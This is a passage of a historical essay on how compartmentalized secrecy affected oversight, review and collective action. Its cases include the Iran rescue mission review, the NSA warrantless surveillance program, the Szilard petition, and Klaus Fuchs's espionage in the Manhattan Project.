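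The group thought more contact was unlikely to have changed the outcome that night, and acknowledged that the subject of dust might never have come up. The forecast for 24 April did not predict poor visibility over long stretches of the route, so a forecaster could have given only a general warning. The group suggested that this warning might have helped the pilots make a better-informed decision when they met the dust, perhaps to turn back together and try again another night.

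Radio silence caused a related problem. The pilot who turned back in the dust had lost several important instruments and did not know that the air was clear at Desert One. He later said he would have continued if he had known, and one more working helicopter there would have let the mission go on. The flight leader had landed and described the dust to the task force commander over a special radio, but the other crews could not hear the call. Radio silence was meant to keep the Iranians from detecting the flight, and the crews would have needed it even if everyone in the task force had known the whole plan.

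The force never held a full rehearsal with all its units, partly because the commander thought that bringing them together regularly would endanger secrecy. Concern for secrecy also apparently encouraged planners to take as few helicopters as possible. Holloway's group thought that a planner without such constraints would probably have wanted at least ten. But the planners had other reasons for choosing eight, including 18 months of reliability figures for that type of helicopter, and the mission might have failed even with ten.

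Early in the planning, officers considered asking a few people experienced in special operations to review the plan as it developed. They decided against it to limit the number of people who knew, so the planners largely checked their own work. The Joint Chiefs heard three briefings on the plan, but the staff who would normally have examined it did not do so. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody issued a complete written plan that the Chiefs could have studied in their offices.

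The group considered this a serious omission, because a good reviewer might have raised many of the other problems in time. It thought several carefully chosen people, working apart from the planners, should have tested the plan against the worst cases. They could have done so, in its view, "without necessarily degrading security", though it admitted that every additional person might increase the risk of a leak.

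Holloway's officers disagreed most over how much secrecy was too much. The mission stayed secret until the accident, and they could not say how far the task force could have relaxed its secrecy rules before the mission leaked. They agreed unanimously that no single action had caused the failure and that none of their alternatives would have guaranteed success.

They also blamed how the task force was put together. The Joint Chiefs had built it from scratch instead of using an existing plan, and some officers did not know exactly who was in charge of whom. William Odom, of the National Security Council staff, read the complete report and was harsher in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*. He thought the evidence was devastating about the Joint Chiefs' ability to plan and conduct such operations, a problem that better contact between pilots and forecasters would not have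 fixed.

### Keeping overseers away from the work

Separating workers from each other is different from separating overseers from the work. Planners of the Iran mission did both when they kept pilots away from forecasters and decided against a review group, but an organization can do either one alone. For example, it could divide its staff into small teams and still let a few independent reviewers see everything those teams do.

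Separating teams and excluding reviewers carry different risks. When two teams cannot talk, a manager above them may still notice that one has what the other needs. Without reviewers, the only people who can find a mistake may be those who made it or those who want the program to continue. Adding reviewers also exposes a secret to fewer people than opening all the teams to one another would. Each reviewer still links teams that are otherwise separated, so choosing them carefully matters.

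The Manhattan Project's investigators were well placed to catch a careless engineer, but they answered to Groves and so could not easily challenge his decisions. Independent oversight requires someone who can see the work and does not depend on its managers.

### Surveillance without warrants

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain communications into and out of the United States without court orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required an order from a special court for such surveillance. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days.

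Congress later required the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of five agencies to review the program. Their unclassified *Report on the President's Surveillance Program*, published on 10 July 2009, shows what can happen when a program's managers decide which overseers may know about it.

The White House strictly controlled access to the program. For the first year and a half, only three people at the Justice Department had access: Attorney General John Ashcroft; James Baker, whose office handled applications to the surveillance court; and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel. That office tells the rest of the government what the law permits, and its lawyers normally check one another's opinions. Yoo's superior, Jay Bybee, was never given access, so Yoo worked on the program's legality without the usual review. He issued his first opinion directly about the program on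 2 November, about a month after it began.

The inspectors general described errors of fact and law in Yoo's opinions. He did not accurately describe some of the activities he declared legal. He left out the Supreme Court's 1952 *Youngstown* decision, a leading case on a president's power to do what Congress has forbidden. He also did not address a section of the 1978 law that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress had considered wartime surveillance and set a limit on it.

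Yoo left in 2003. Patrick Philbin, who took over his work on the program, was read in, and so was Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the office that October. They found that the opinions did not match what the NSA was actually doing. They took their concerns to James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, and the White House agreed to give him access, which his predecessor had never had.

In March 2004, the Justice Department refused to certify parts of the program as legal. The President renewed it anyway, with the White House counsel signing in place of the Attorney General. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and other senior officials prepared to resign. Later that month, the President modified the program and stopped some activities that the department believed had no legal support. In May, Goldsmith wrote a new legal opinion that relied mainly on Congress's September 2001 authorization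 to use military force.

The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the government had relied on a single lawyer for the first legal assessment. He concluded that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed. He also found that the White House's controls had undermined the department's ability to do its legal work early in the program.

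This case provides stronger evidence of the harm compartments cause than the inquiries into missed warnings do. Hindsight is less of a problem because the new lawyers found the errors more than a year before newspapers revealed the secret program in December 2005. The program was also largely the same before and after the lawyers arrived, and the main change was who could examine it.

Other things had changed too. Yoo held a very broad view of presidential power, and a reviewer who shared it might have approved the same legal argument. Goldsmith and Philbin were also more willing to oppose the White House than some other lawyers would have been. The factual mistakes are easier to blame on the missing review, because any careful colleague who knew how the program worked could have caught them.

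It is less clear why the White House kept the list so short. Officials may have wanted to protect a valuable source, to avoid objections, or both. The inspectors general interviewed more than 200 people, but the people who knew most about the decision largely did not explain it. Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009) notes that Ashcroft, Yoo, former CIA Director George Tenet and David Addington, a top aide to Vice President Dick Cheney, all refused to speak to the inspectors general.

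The restrictions kept out other overseers too. The NSA's own inspector general was not given access to the program until August 2002, about ten months after it started. The presiding judge of the surveillance court learned of it in January 2002, but the White House did not give the court's other judges access until 2006. Until then, ordinary applications for court orders could include information from the program without those judges knowing where it came from.

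Too few analysts also had access to the program, particularly at the CIA. At first, a disproportionate number of the CIA employees with access were senior managers. CIA officers told their inspector general that too few working-level staff could use the program's reports, and that those who could had too many other duties. The analysts who wrote the threat assessments supporting each renewal also initially lacked access and did not know what their assessments were for. Not knowing may have kept them from slanting the assessments in the program's favor, but it also left them unable to object if someone misused their work.

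FBI agents received leads from the program without a full account of their origin. Some complained that the leads had too little detail, and the Justice Department's inspector general linked part of their frustration to the program's extreme compartmentalization. Most of the leads had no connection to terrorism. More background might have helped agents decide which to pursue first, but it could not have improved the leads themselves. The program's overall effectiveness was unclear, according to a *New York Times* account that Nancy Pelosi's office reproduced in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

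Congressional committees received a full classified report in 2009, alongside the public one, but the public had to wait much longer for the details. The National Security Archive argued in *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) that the government should also release the legal opinions the inspectors general had criticized, which the Archive was already suing to obtain. The government eventually released a partly declassified version of the full report after *The New York Times* sued, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General.

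## Whether compartments kept staff from acting together

In 2004, officials prepared to resign together over the NSA's warrantless surveillance. They could coordinate because the White House had given the leading ones access to the program. Two years earlier, hardly anyone at the Justice Department knew enough about it to object or to find others who would.

Compartments may often stop people from acting together, but a plan that never forms leaves no record. One unusually well-documented attempt comes from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists tried in 1944 and 1945 to influence how the government used the atomic bomb.

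### What a joint plan requires

Before people can act together, they have to find others who share their view, and each has to know that the others know the view is shared. If a hundred scientists oppose a decision but each believes he is the only one, they will probably all keep quiet. People who have found each other then have to agree on what to do and divide up the work.

Compartments interfere most with finding allies, because workers who don't know they are helping to build a bomb cannot object to its use. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few people at any site in Groves's project knew enough about their own jobs to consider signing a petition.

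Restrictions on conversation make it harder for staff to compare views and settle on a plan. One letter may reveal that a colleague agrees, but a plan usually takes several drafts and some arguing. Dividing the work is the easiest part of acting together in compartments, because each person can carry out a task without knowing about the others.

Protesters also need a way to reach someone who can grant what they want. Spies and saboteurs don't.

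### Unanimous opinions that went nowhere

In 1944, well before the scientists argued over using the bomb on Japan, Leo Szilard complained in a memorandum for Vannevar Bush that scientists could not discuss the issues adequately, which made it hard to form sound opinions. Even when they reached definite views individually, he wrote, they could not put "collective recommendations" on record.

Szilard's own examples suggest that the scientists found it easier to agree than to act on their agreement. At a meeting at Columbia around the end of 1941, they all agreed that Arthur Compton needed authority to buy materials for his new Chicago laboratory. Nobody recorded this or told Bush, who found out gradually by talking to three of them. In September 1942, the Chicago scientists were just as united against moving their experimental reactor to Tennessee. Szilard wrote that they came close to "open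 revolt", but the reactor went there anyway.

A directive that same month told the laboratory to stop developing cooling systems that could not be ready for production in time, but staff defied it. According to Szilard, the water-cooled design that du Pont later adopted would not have existed if everyone had obeyed.

Szilard is the only witness here. If he was roughly right, scientists within one laboratory could find each other, agree and even disobey, but they had much more trouble getting a shared opinion to the people in charge.

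### The Franck Report

By 1944 the Chicago laboratory had solved most of its main problems. Groves wanted people to stick to their assigned work, but many at Chicago now had time to think about what the bomb would mean after the war.

The scientists did not all know about each other. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes John Simpson, a young physicist at the laboratory, who did not know that Szilard and James Franck, another senior physicist, were discussing the same questions as he was. He blamed the security conditions. The younger scientists held their own seminars. When the Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, they scheduled meetings in a small room with a large anteroom, and the people waiting in the anteroom held the discussion. The restrictions delayed the younger scientists but did not stop them from later joining the senior group.

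In March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb, and Groves replied that he had heard no rumors of it.

On 2 June, Compton briefed his staff about the Interim Committee, a group that Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on atomic energy. The briefing set off a "flurry of activity", according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Franck chaired a seven-member committee that included Szilard, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report.

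In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. The committee finished its report nine days after Compton's briefing, so compartments could hardly have slowed this stage of the work much.

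The committee was already too late, because the Interim Committee had agreed on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers says historians believe President Harry Truman made the decision later that day.

It is unclear whether the Chicago scientists knew of the Interim Committee's advice on immediate use of the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says Compton reported the committee's findings to them, but Byers thinks he left out that advice. The Franck Report itself fits her version a little better, because it urges the country's leaders to weigh the question carefully, as if it were still open. But the scientists might have written this even if they had known of the advice.

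Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson with a covering memo that, in Byers's view, he probably wrote to weaken its effect. Four days later Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the Interim Committee's scientific advisers, wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Military censors permanently inked out some sentences in every copy of the report, including the original.

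### One petition at three sites

Szilard tried again in July. The Army had suddenly forbidden telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and he inferred from the ban that a test of the bomb must be near, which was roughly what the Army wanted to hide. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, by Gest, describes what followed. Gest was a chemist at Oak Ridge who signed the petition and later searched the National Archives to find out what had become of it.

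Szilard sent an early draft of his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he asked them to give every member of their groups a chance to sign. He thought the petition had little chance of changing the decision, but he wanted many scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" as morally opposed to using the bombs.

Some colleagues objected to the wording, and Szilard moderated it. The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan knew the Allies' terms in detail and still refused to surrender. Even in that case, it asked him to consider the moral responsibilities involved.

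At Chicago, 70 people signed the petition, including Szilard, though other accounts count 67 or 68. The signers included junior chemists, research assistants and a technician as well as senior scientists.

The physicist Eugene Wigner carried a copy to Oak Ridge, where scientists signed their own petition. It asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb's power before using it without restriction. Army officers stopped the petition from circulating, arguing that it hinted the bomb was nearly ready. Gest found 67 Oak Ridge signatures, fewer than the 88 in Peter Wyden's book on the bomb. He also found 18 on a separate petition of 13 July. If those signers also worked at Oak Ridge, the total would be 85, close to Wyden's figure.

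Nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos. Edward Teller had meant to, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply that kind of political pressure. Teller later told an interviewer that he was ashamed of giving in. Gest mentions that a historian doubts this, because some evidence suggests that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

About 152 people signed the three versions of the petition, a tiny share of the project's workforce. Gest found no evidence that Szilard, who organized it, ever learned how many people at Oak Ridge had supported him, so Szilard may not have known that he had about as many supporters there as in his own laboratory.

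Compartments alone do not explain the differences between the sites. Los Alamos had the fewest internal divisions, yet no one there signed the petition. Byers points to the laboratory's race to assemble the bombs. Feynman said near the end of his life that, in the rush, he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. Oppenheimer's authority also mattered. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of the petition but felt that the military had made up its mind long before.

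At Oak Ridge, the scientists had already found each other and were signing a petition when officers ordered them to stop. Compartments had reduced the number of possible signers, but the Army still needed a direct order to stop the rest.

### A petition that never reached the President

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to Truman, but his colleagues pressed him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file, and it never reached Truman.

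A 1946 War Department memorandum gives the official reasons: the proper authorities had already settled the question, and scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the Interim Committee's scientific advisers. The President was also out of the country. Some accounts, including Gest's, add that Stimson was still in Europe, but Gest notes elsewhere that Stimson had returned on 30 July.

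Nichols told Groves that the petitions and other papers he was forwarding generally supported the plans for using the bomb. He relied on a poll at Chicago, in which 15% of the scientists wanted whatever military use would most effectively bring about Japan's surrender. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use, so officials could describe this group as supporting either military use or a demonstration first. Nichols later added the two groups and reported that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". A 1960 magazine article instead added the 46% to those who preferred a demonstration in the United States, and reported that 72% wanted a demonstration first.

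Truman might well have used the bomb even if he had read the petition. Gest regretted that officials kept it from Truman, but he agreed with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum to reverse.

### After August 1945

After the government announced the bomb, scientists could discuss its consequences in public, though many restrictions remained. On 9 August, Nichols warned Oak Ridge residents to reveal nothing beyond what was in the official releases.

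Szilard tried to publish his petition, but Groves wanted it classified as secret. Szilard asked for a written reason and received a three-page letter marked "Secret". The officer who wrote it assumed, without claiming to know, that Groves did not want readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work. The petition stayed classified until 1958.

Scientists still organized quickly. That fall they formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere, and by November these had joined into a national federation. They lobbied against a bill they thought would give the military too much control over atomic energy. Szilard was active in efforts to shape this legislation, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. In 1946, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

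Nearly everything else had changed along with the secrecy, so it isn't clear that secrecy had been holding the scientists back. The war was over, so the work was less urgent and protesters no longer had to worry that they might prolong the fighting. Scientists could appeal to newspapers and members of Congress, and they had months to do it, whereas only about three weeks had passed between the final petition and the bombing of Hiroshima.

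Scientists at Los Alamos could talk fairly freely among themselves before August but produced no petition. They formed an association soon afterward. Removing internal compartments cannot explain the change, because Los Alamos had few of them, but easier contact with the other sites may have helped.

The comparison shows that scientists could still organize after wartime secrecy. They formed a national movement within about three months, although some of the groundwork was older. According to Gest, scientists at Oak Ridge had set up an association to discuss atomic weapons by early 1945. The restrictions probably delayed the scientists more than they weakened them, but when a decision has a deadline, a delay can prevent people from influencing it as effectively as a ban.

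### Why conspirators form cells

A petition identifies everyone who signs it. Szilard's cover letter had assured colleagues that they risked no more than the displeasure of some officials. After the war, someone drew up lists that sorted the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The lists alone do not prove this, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says many signers could not get the clearances they needed for later weapons work. Others avoided that work because of moral objections.

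Criminals risk much worse than losing a clearance, so they often divide themselves into cells whose members know little about the rest of the organization. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) use a mathematical model in *How to Organize Crime* to work out when this makes sense.

In their model, criminals cannot take a cheating partner to court, so they need some other reason to trust each other. Information can provide one, because if you know enough about your partner to hurt him, he has more reason to keep his side of the bargain. The trade-off is that if the police catch you, they may learn what you know and catch him too.

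An example shows how quickly the danger grows. Suppose a gang has ten members. Each year, the police have a 10% chance of catching each of nine members through their own investigation, but only a 1% chance of catching the tenth, who is well hidden. Anyone they catch reveals everything he knows.

| Who knows about whom | Yearly risk for an ordinary member | Who can punish a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about anyone | 10% | Nobody |
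| Two ordinary members know about each other | 19% | The partner |
| Only the hidden member knows about the others | 11% | The hidden member |
| Everyone knows about everyone | 62% | Everyone |

In a pair, a member stays safe only if the police catch neither partner, so his risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If everyone knows about everyone, he stays safe only if the police catch none of the ten members. With a hidden leader, an ordinary member's risk barely rises, because the police are unlikely to catch the one person who could betray him. But nobody has a hold over the leader, so the others have less reason to trust him.

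Baccara and Bar-Isaac find that the best structure for a gang depends on how the risk of being caught is spread among its members. If the members are about equally likely to be caught, the gang should either share no information or form pairs whose members know about each other. If one member is much harder to catch, a hierarchy can be better, with that person holding the information about the others. The police can therefore affect how a gang organizes itself by choosing whom to watch, since neglecting one member makes him a natural leader.

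The model explains why cells and hierarchies could be sensible, but it does not show that real gangs chose them for these reasons. It also concerns how to keep members cooperating once they already have a joint venture. This affects any comparison with Groves's compartments, because the founder of a network of cells can recruit people who share the aim, or tell them what it is. By the time the cells exist, the members have largely got past the steps that compartments block best.

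An employer who divides the staff before they find each other may keep them from forming a plan. If they already have a plan, the same divisions could help them hide it, since a manager who catches one participant will learn little about the others. Soviet intelligence tried to protect its spies in the Manhattan Project this way, by using separate couriers.

### Petitioners and plotters

A ban on discussing work outside one's compartment applies equally to a moral protest and a plan for sabotage, so the officers at Oak Ridge could stop the petition without deciding whether it was right. Their stated reason may have been sincere, because the petition did imply that the United States had a usable bomb.

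Such a ban probably hinders honest people more than dishonest ones, such as spies, who would not feel bound by it. In 1944, Niels Bohr failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control of atomic energy. According to Byers, Albert Einstein then suggested that he and Bohr inform leading scientists in other countries themselves, but they did not because Bohr thought they should respect the wartime security rules. Teller dropped his plan to circulate the petition after Oppenheimer advised against it, and Szilard reluctantly used official channels.

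Historians still disagree about whether the bombings were necessary, and so about whether the scientists' advice was good. But the people making the decision could not use or rebut advice that never reached them. Szilard sent his petition through official channels, and it ended up in a file. Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to the President "with the proper comments", in a letter of 25 July that Gest quotes. He thought this would make it easier to keep scientists with political ideas within those channels.

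## How secrets crossed the compartments: Klaus Fuchs and others

Szilard and most of his fellow petitioners kept to official channels, so the Army could stop their petition by controlling those channels. Spies in the same project bypassed the channels. At least four people at Los Alamos gave secrets to the Soviet Union. The best placed of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave away work from more than one site. Whether his case was a failure of compartmentalization, as it appears to be, depends on how much protection compartments can offer.

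### What division should achieve

Suppose 100 people work on a secret project, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking everything he knows. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 63%. If all 100 know everything, a single leak gives away the whole project.

If the project is split into ten compartments of ten people, each compartment has a 9.6% chance of leaking, because all ten members keep quiet with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The enemy gets everything only if all ten compartments leak, which has a probability of 0.0956¹⁰, or about 6 in 100 billion.

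Compartments limit what each leak gives away, but they don't change the chance that someone leaks. On average, the enemy gets slightly less than one compartment out of ten.

Real projects also need people who work across compartments. If two more people who know everything join, each with the same 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. This makes a total loss roughly 300 million times more likely than it was without them.

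The result also depends on people leaking independently of one another. Suppose a shared cause, such as a political belief or a flaw in the vetting, has a 1% chance of making all 100 people leak, and otherwise nobody leaks. The enemy then has a 1% chance of getting everything, however the manager divides the staff.

| Arrangement | Chance that something leaks | Chance that everything leaks |
|---|---|---|
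| 100 people who all know everything | 63% | 63% |
| Ten compartments of ten | 63% | About 6 in 100 billion |
| Ten compartments of ten, plus two bridges | 64% | 2% |
| Ten compartments of ten, where all leak or none do | 1% | 1% |

Nobody knows how likely a cleared person is to leak, so these figures are only illustrative. They are also based on the assumption that leakers turn up at random, whereas a spy service can seek out the people with the widest access.

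According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian bomb work. Only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital importance, partly because the work was compartmentalized and partly because most employees lacked the training to understand the main secrets and pass them on.

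A few hundred is still a lot of people to trust. If 300 people had such access and each had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. For that to fall below 10%, each person's chance of leaking would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,800. Compartments had made the problem much smaller, but secrecy still depended on vetting those few hundred people well. The Joint Committee thought security officers could not concentrate on them, because the officers also had to keep every other employee from alerting Germany to the project's existence.

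### One clearance, accepted three times

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933, after the Nazis took power. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls invited him to work on Tube Alloys, the British atomic bomb project, and he received security clearance that year, according to the UK Government's *What's the Context* (2020). MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had concerns about Fuchs, but Peierls vouched for him (Kassimeris and Price, *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, 2023).

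The British had a report from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, that named Fuchs as a communist. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament in 1950 that the Gestapo had accused everybody of being a communist, and that officials had found nothing to support the claim about Fuchs. But the writer Rebecca West, in an account reprinted by the Joint Committee, wrote that a British tribunal had accepted Fuchs's party membership as proof that he was anti-Nazi. If she was right, officials had better evidence than the Gestapo's word. Kassimeris and Price add that Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with communist sympathies during the war, because winning it took priority.

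Fuchs arrived in the United States in December 1943 with a team of British scientists. The British had assured Groves that they had cleared everyone on the team, and the Army accepted this without checking further. In April 1943, the FBI had agreed not to investigate anyone connected with the bomb unless military intelligence asked. In March 1944, the Bureau asked who belonged to the British team, and the Army supplied Fuchs's name but never requested an investigation.

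The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, did much the same. When Fuchs visited the United States that November, the Commission cleared him after exchanging letters with a British office in Washington. Its general manager told the FBI in 1950 that its policy was to accept British and Canadian clearances, just as those countries accepted American ones.

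Three authorities had now approved Fuchs, but only the British had examined him. Suppose three agencies each miss one spy in ten. If they check independently, one spy in a thousand gets past all three, but if the second and third accept the first agency's answer, one in ten does.

The Army had reasons for not asking Britain about its procedures. Britain was a sovereign ally and might have resented the questions, and American investigators could not have learned much in wartime about Fuchs, who had spent most of his life in Germany. According to the Joint Committee, American scientists were almost unanimous that they could not have finished the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues. More careful checks might have helped, but refusing the British team would have delayed the bomb.

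### What Fuchs could see

In New York, Fuchs worked on the gaseous diffusion process for enriching uranium. Karl Cohen, who directed theoretical work on the process at Columbia, wrote in a letter to the Joint Committee that British visitors needed a pass listing the people they could see, the topics they could discuss and the dates of the visit. These rules kept little from Fuchs, because he needed the information for his assigned work.

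Fuchs's task was to calculate how irregular flow through the planned Oak Ridge plant would affect its output. According to Manson Benedict, who headed process development at Kellex, the company designing the plant, Fuchs had to know the number and size of the plant's stages, their operating temperatures and pressures, and how much uranium-235 the plant would produce and at what purity. On 22 December 1943, he also attended a review chaired by Groves that covered the plant's pumps, valves, controls and barriers one by one.

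Benedict added that the British team's calculations were helpful, but that none was vital to the plant's success. Groves could therefore have kept Fuchs out of this work with some inconvenience. But that was much harder to see before Fuchs confessed, and Benedict also thought one of Fuchs's earlier reports from Britain was outstanding.

Cohen thought that Fuchs could have reconstructed the whole diffusion program from scattered pieces. The plant's design variables depended on one another, so an expert who knew a few of them could use theory to work out the rest within narrow limits, while a clerk who saw the same numbers would have learned only those numbers. Restricting documents therefore protects less against people who understand the subject well, and they are often the people who need the documents most.

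Cohen also thought that Fuchs knew a great deal before he reached New York. The British, unlike the Americans, let their theoretical physicists work on every part of the project, so American compartments could not protect what Fuchs had already learned in Britain. In Cohen's view, by the end of 1943 Fuchs understood the project as a whole about as well as the Americans with the most responsibility for it.

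Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and joined the Theoretical Division under Hans Bethe. He specialized in implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. He also estimated how much energy a bomb would release, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014).

Bethe said in 1950 that Fuchs "knew everything we did". Fuchs learned some of this because the laboratory was open, with Oppenheimer's colloquium as one example, but the British team also had special privileges. In a letter that the Joint Committee quotes, Oppenheimer wrote that the team had access to all information and reports, even on work in which its members had no direct part. Fuchs could read any document about the hydrogen bomb, for example, and in 1946 he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent on a way to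 ignite one. The need-to-know rule hardly applied to him at Los Alamos, whereas in New York he had needed most of what he saw.

The division between sites limited what Fuchs knew. His expertise in making bomb material concerned uranium-235, but the Soviet Union also wanted to know about the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford. The Joint Committee thought that without another source, Soviet scientists would have had to fill a broad gap themselves.

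Two other scientists, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, could have helped fill that gap. Both worked on reactors in Canada and visited the Chicago laboratory, whose scientists had worked out the problems of Hanford's reactors. May confessed to giving the Soviets a written report and samples of uranium. Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, and the committee could only speculate that he had been passing on secrets. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) treats him as a spy, though he always denied being one.

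### What he handed over, and when

According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, Fuchs initiated contact with Soviet intelligence by approaching an exiled German communist in late 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. He met Soviet agents every two or three months in Britain. The Joint Committee reports that he first gave them only papers he had written, but soon began passing on everything he had.

In the United States, Fuchs handed material to Harry Gold, a chemist and courier whom he knew only as "Raymond". They met in New York until Fuchs left for New Mexico, and the Soviets then lost track of him for a while. OSTI dates this gap to early 1944, but according to the Joint Committee, the New York meetings continued until August, so the gap probably came later that year.

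Fuchs met a Soviet contact again in Boston in February 1945, and saw Gold two or three times in Santa Fe. He told Gold about the first atomic explosion, which he had watched in July. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery of Los Alamos material to June 1945, so he may have passed none in Boston, or the Center's account may omit that meeting. Either way, he had given the Soviets a description of the bomb within months of its first use.

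Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos until June 1946. After the war he attended a conference there on the hydrogen bomb, where participants reviewed the latest design ideas (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). He then returned to Britain, became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the atomic research center, and went on spying. In his signed statement, which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he last handed over information in February or March 1949.

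By 1947 the Americans were applying need-to-know to Fuchs quite strictly. On his visit that November he spent 70 minutes at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, where a guard took him from the gate to the director's office. He was allowed to discuss only unclassified matters and to see two instruments the laboratory had already described in a journal. But he had come to the United States for a conference on how to classify the secrets the three countries shared from the war. The American scientist Robert Bacher, who attended, was sure that nobody there told Fuchs anything about weapons he did not already know. Fuchs had learned those secrets at Los Alamos, so restricting his access later could not protect them.

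### How codebreakers exposed him

Security officers caught some spies during the war. The National Counterintelligence Center counts about a hundred suspected cases of espionage in the project. In 1943, investigators found that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to Communist Party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the employees, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless jobs. In 1944, the FBI discovered a Soviet agent who had made contacts at the Chicago laboratory, which dismissed the employees under suspicion.

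None of this worked at Los Alamos. Wellerstein explains that a courier like Gold was useful because security officers watched both weapons scientists and Soviet diplomats, so a meeting between the two would have been conspicuous. Gold was neither, and he attracted no attention. Fuchs attracted little attention himself, as he was known for obeying security rules scrupulously. He later described keeping his friendships and his spying in "two separate compartments" of his mind.

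Harwell's security officer had doubts about Fuchs, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. According to Kassimeris and Price, MI5 found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

The evidence that exposed him came from Venona, an American project to read Soviet intelligence cables, which the British later joined. It began in 1943, after an American intelligence officer grew worried that Stalin might make a separate peace with Germany. The Soviets enciphered the cables with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unreadable to anyone without a copy, as long as each sheet is used only once. Soviet clerks had reused some sheets, which made some of the messages breakable. Meredith Gardner made the first real break in December 1946, and codebreakers eventually read all or part of nearly 3,000 messages, according to the National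 Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

The cables referred to spies by code name. One spy, "Rest", had been in the British team and passed documents to the Soviets in 1944. For a time the evidence fitted both Fuchs and Peierls. On 29 August 1949, the FBI obtained a copy of a document that Rest had handed over and found that Fuchs had written it.

The FBI had other information on Fuchs by then. His name was on a captured German list of Soviet agents and communists and in a notebook that investigators had seen. He also had a sister in Massachusetts whose husband had been in the Communist Party. These clues meant little until the cable gave someone a reason to put them together.

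Venona was so secret that prosecutors could not use it in court. MI5 read Fuchs's mail and listened to his telephone calls from July 1949 but found nothing incriminating. MI5's interrogator, William Skardon, then gained his confidence. Fuchs at first denied everything but confessed in January 1950. That March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum, and he served nine.

The British did not let the FBI question Fuchs until 20 May. MI5's director explained that the law forbade it until the trial and appeal period were over, and that a new interrogator might have damaged Fuchs's trust in Skardon. The FBI complained that the delay had hurt its search for Fuchs's American contacts. When its agents saw him, he identified Gold from photographs.

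Peierls came under suspicion because he shared Fuchs's background and had worked on the same things. MI5 tapped his telephone and opened his mail, but he was not Rest. Kassimeris and Price found that investigators watched several of Fuchs's colleagues for years after his arrest. Britain also introduced more intrusive vetting for people in atomic work.

### Hall, Greenglass, Seborer and Koval

Theodore Hall joined Los Alamos in 1944, aged 18, as its youngest scientist. Late that year he offered his services to the Soviets and gave them a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic idea of implosion. According to OSTI, his information was less detailed than Fuchs's but was important in supplementing and confirming it. Hall had far less authority than Fuchs, but the laboratory was open enough that a junior scientist could still learn how the bomb was meant to work.

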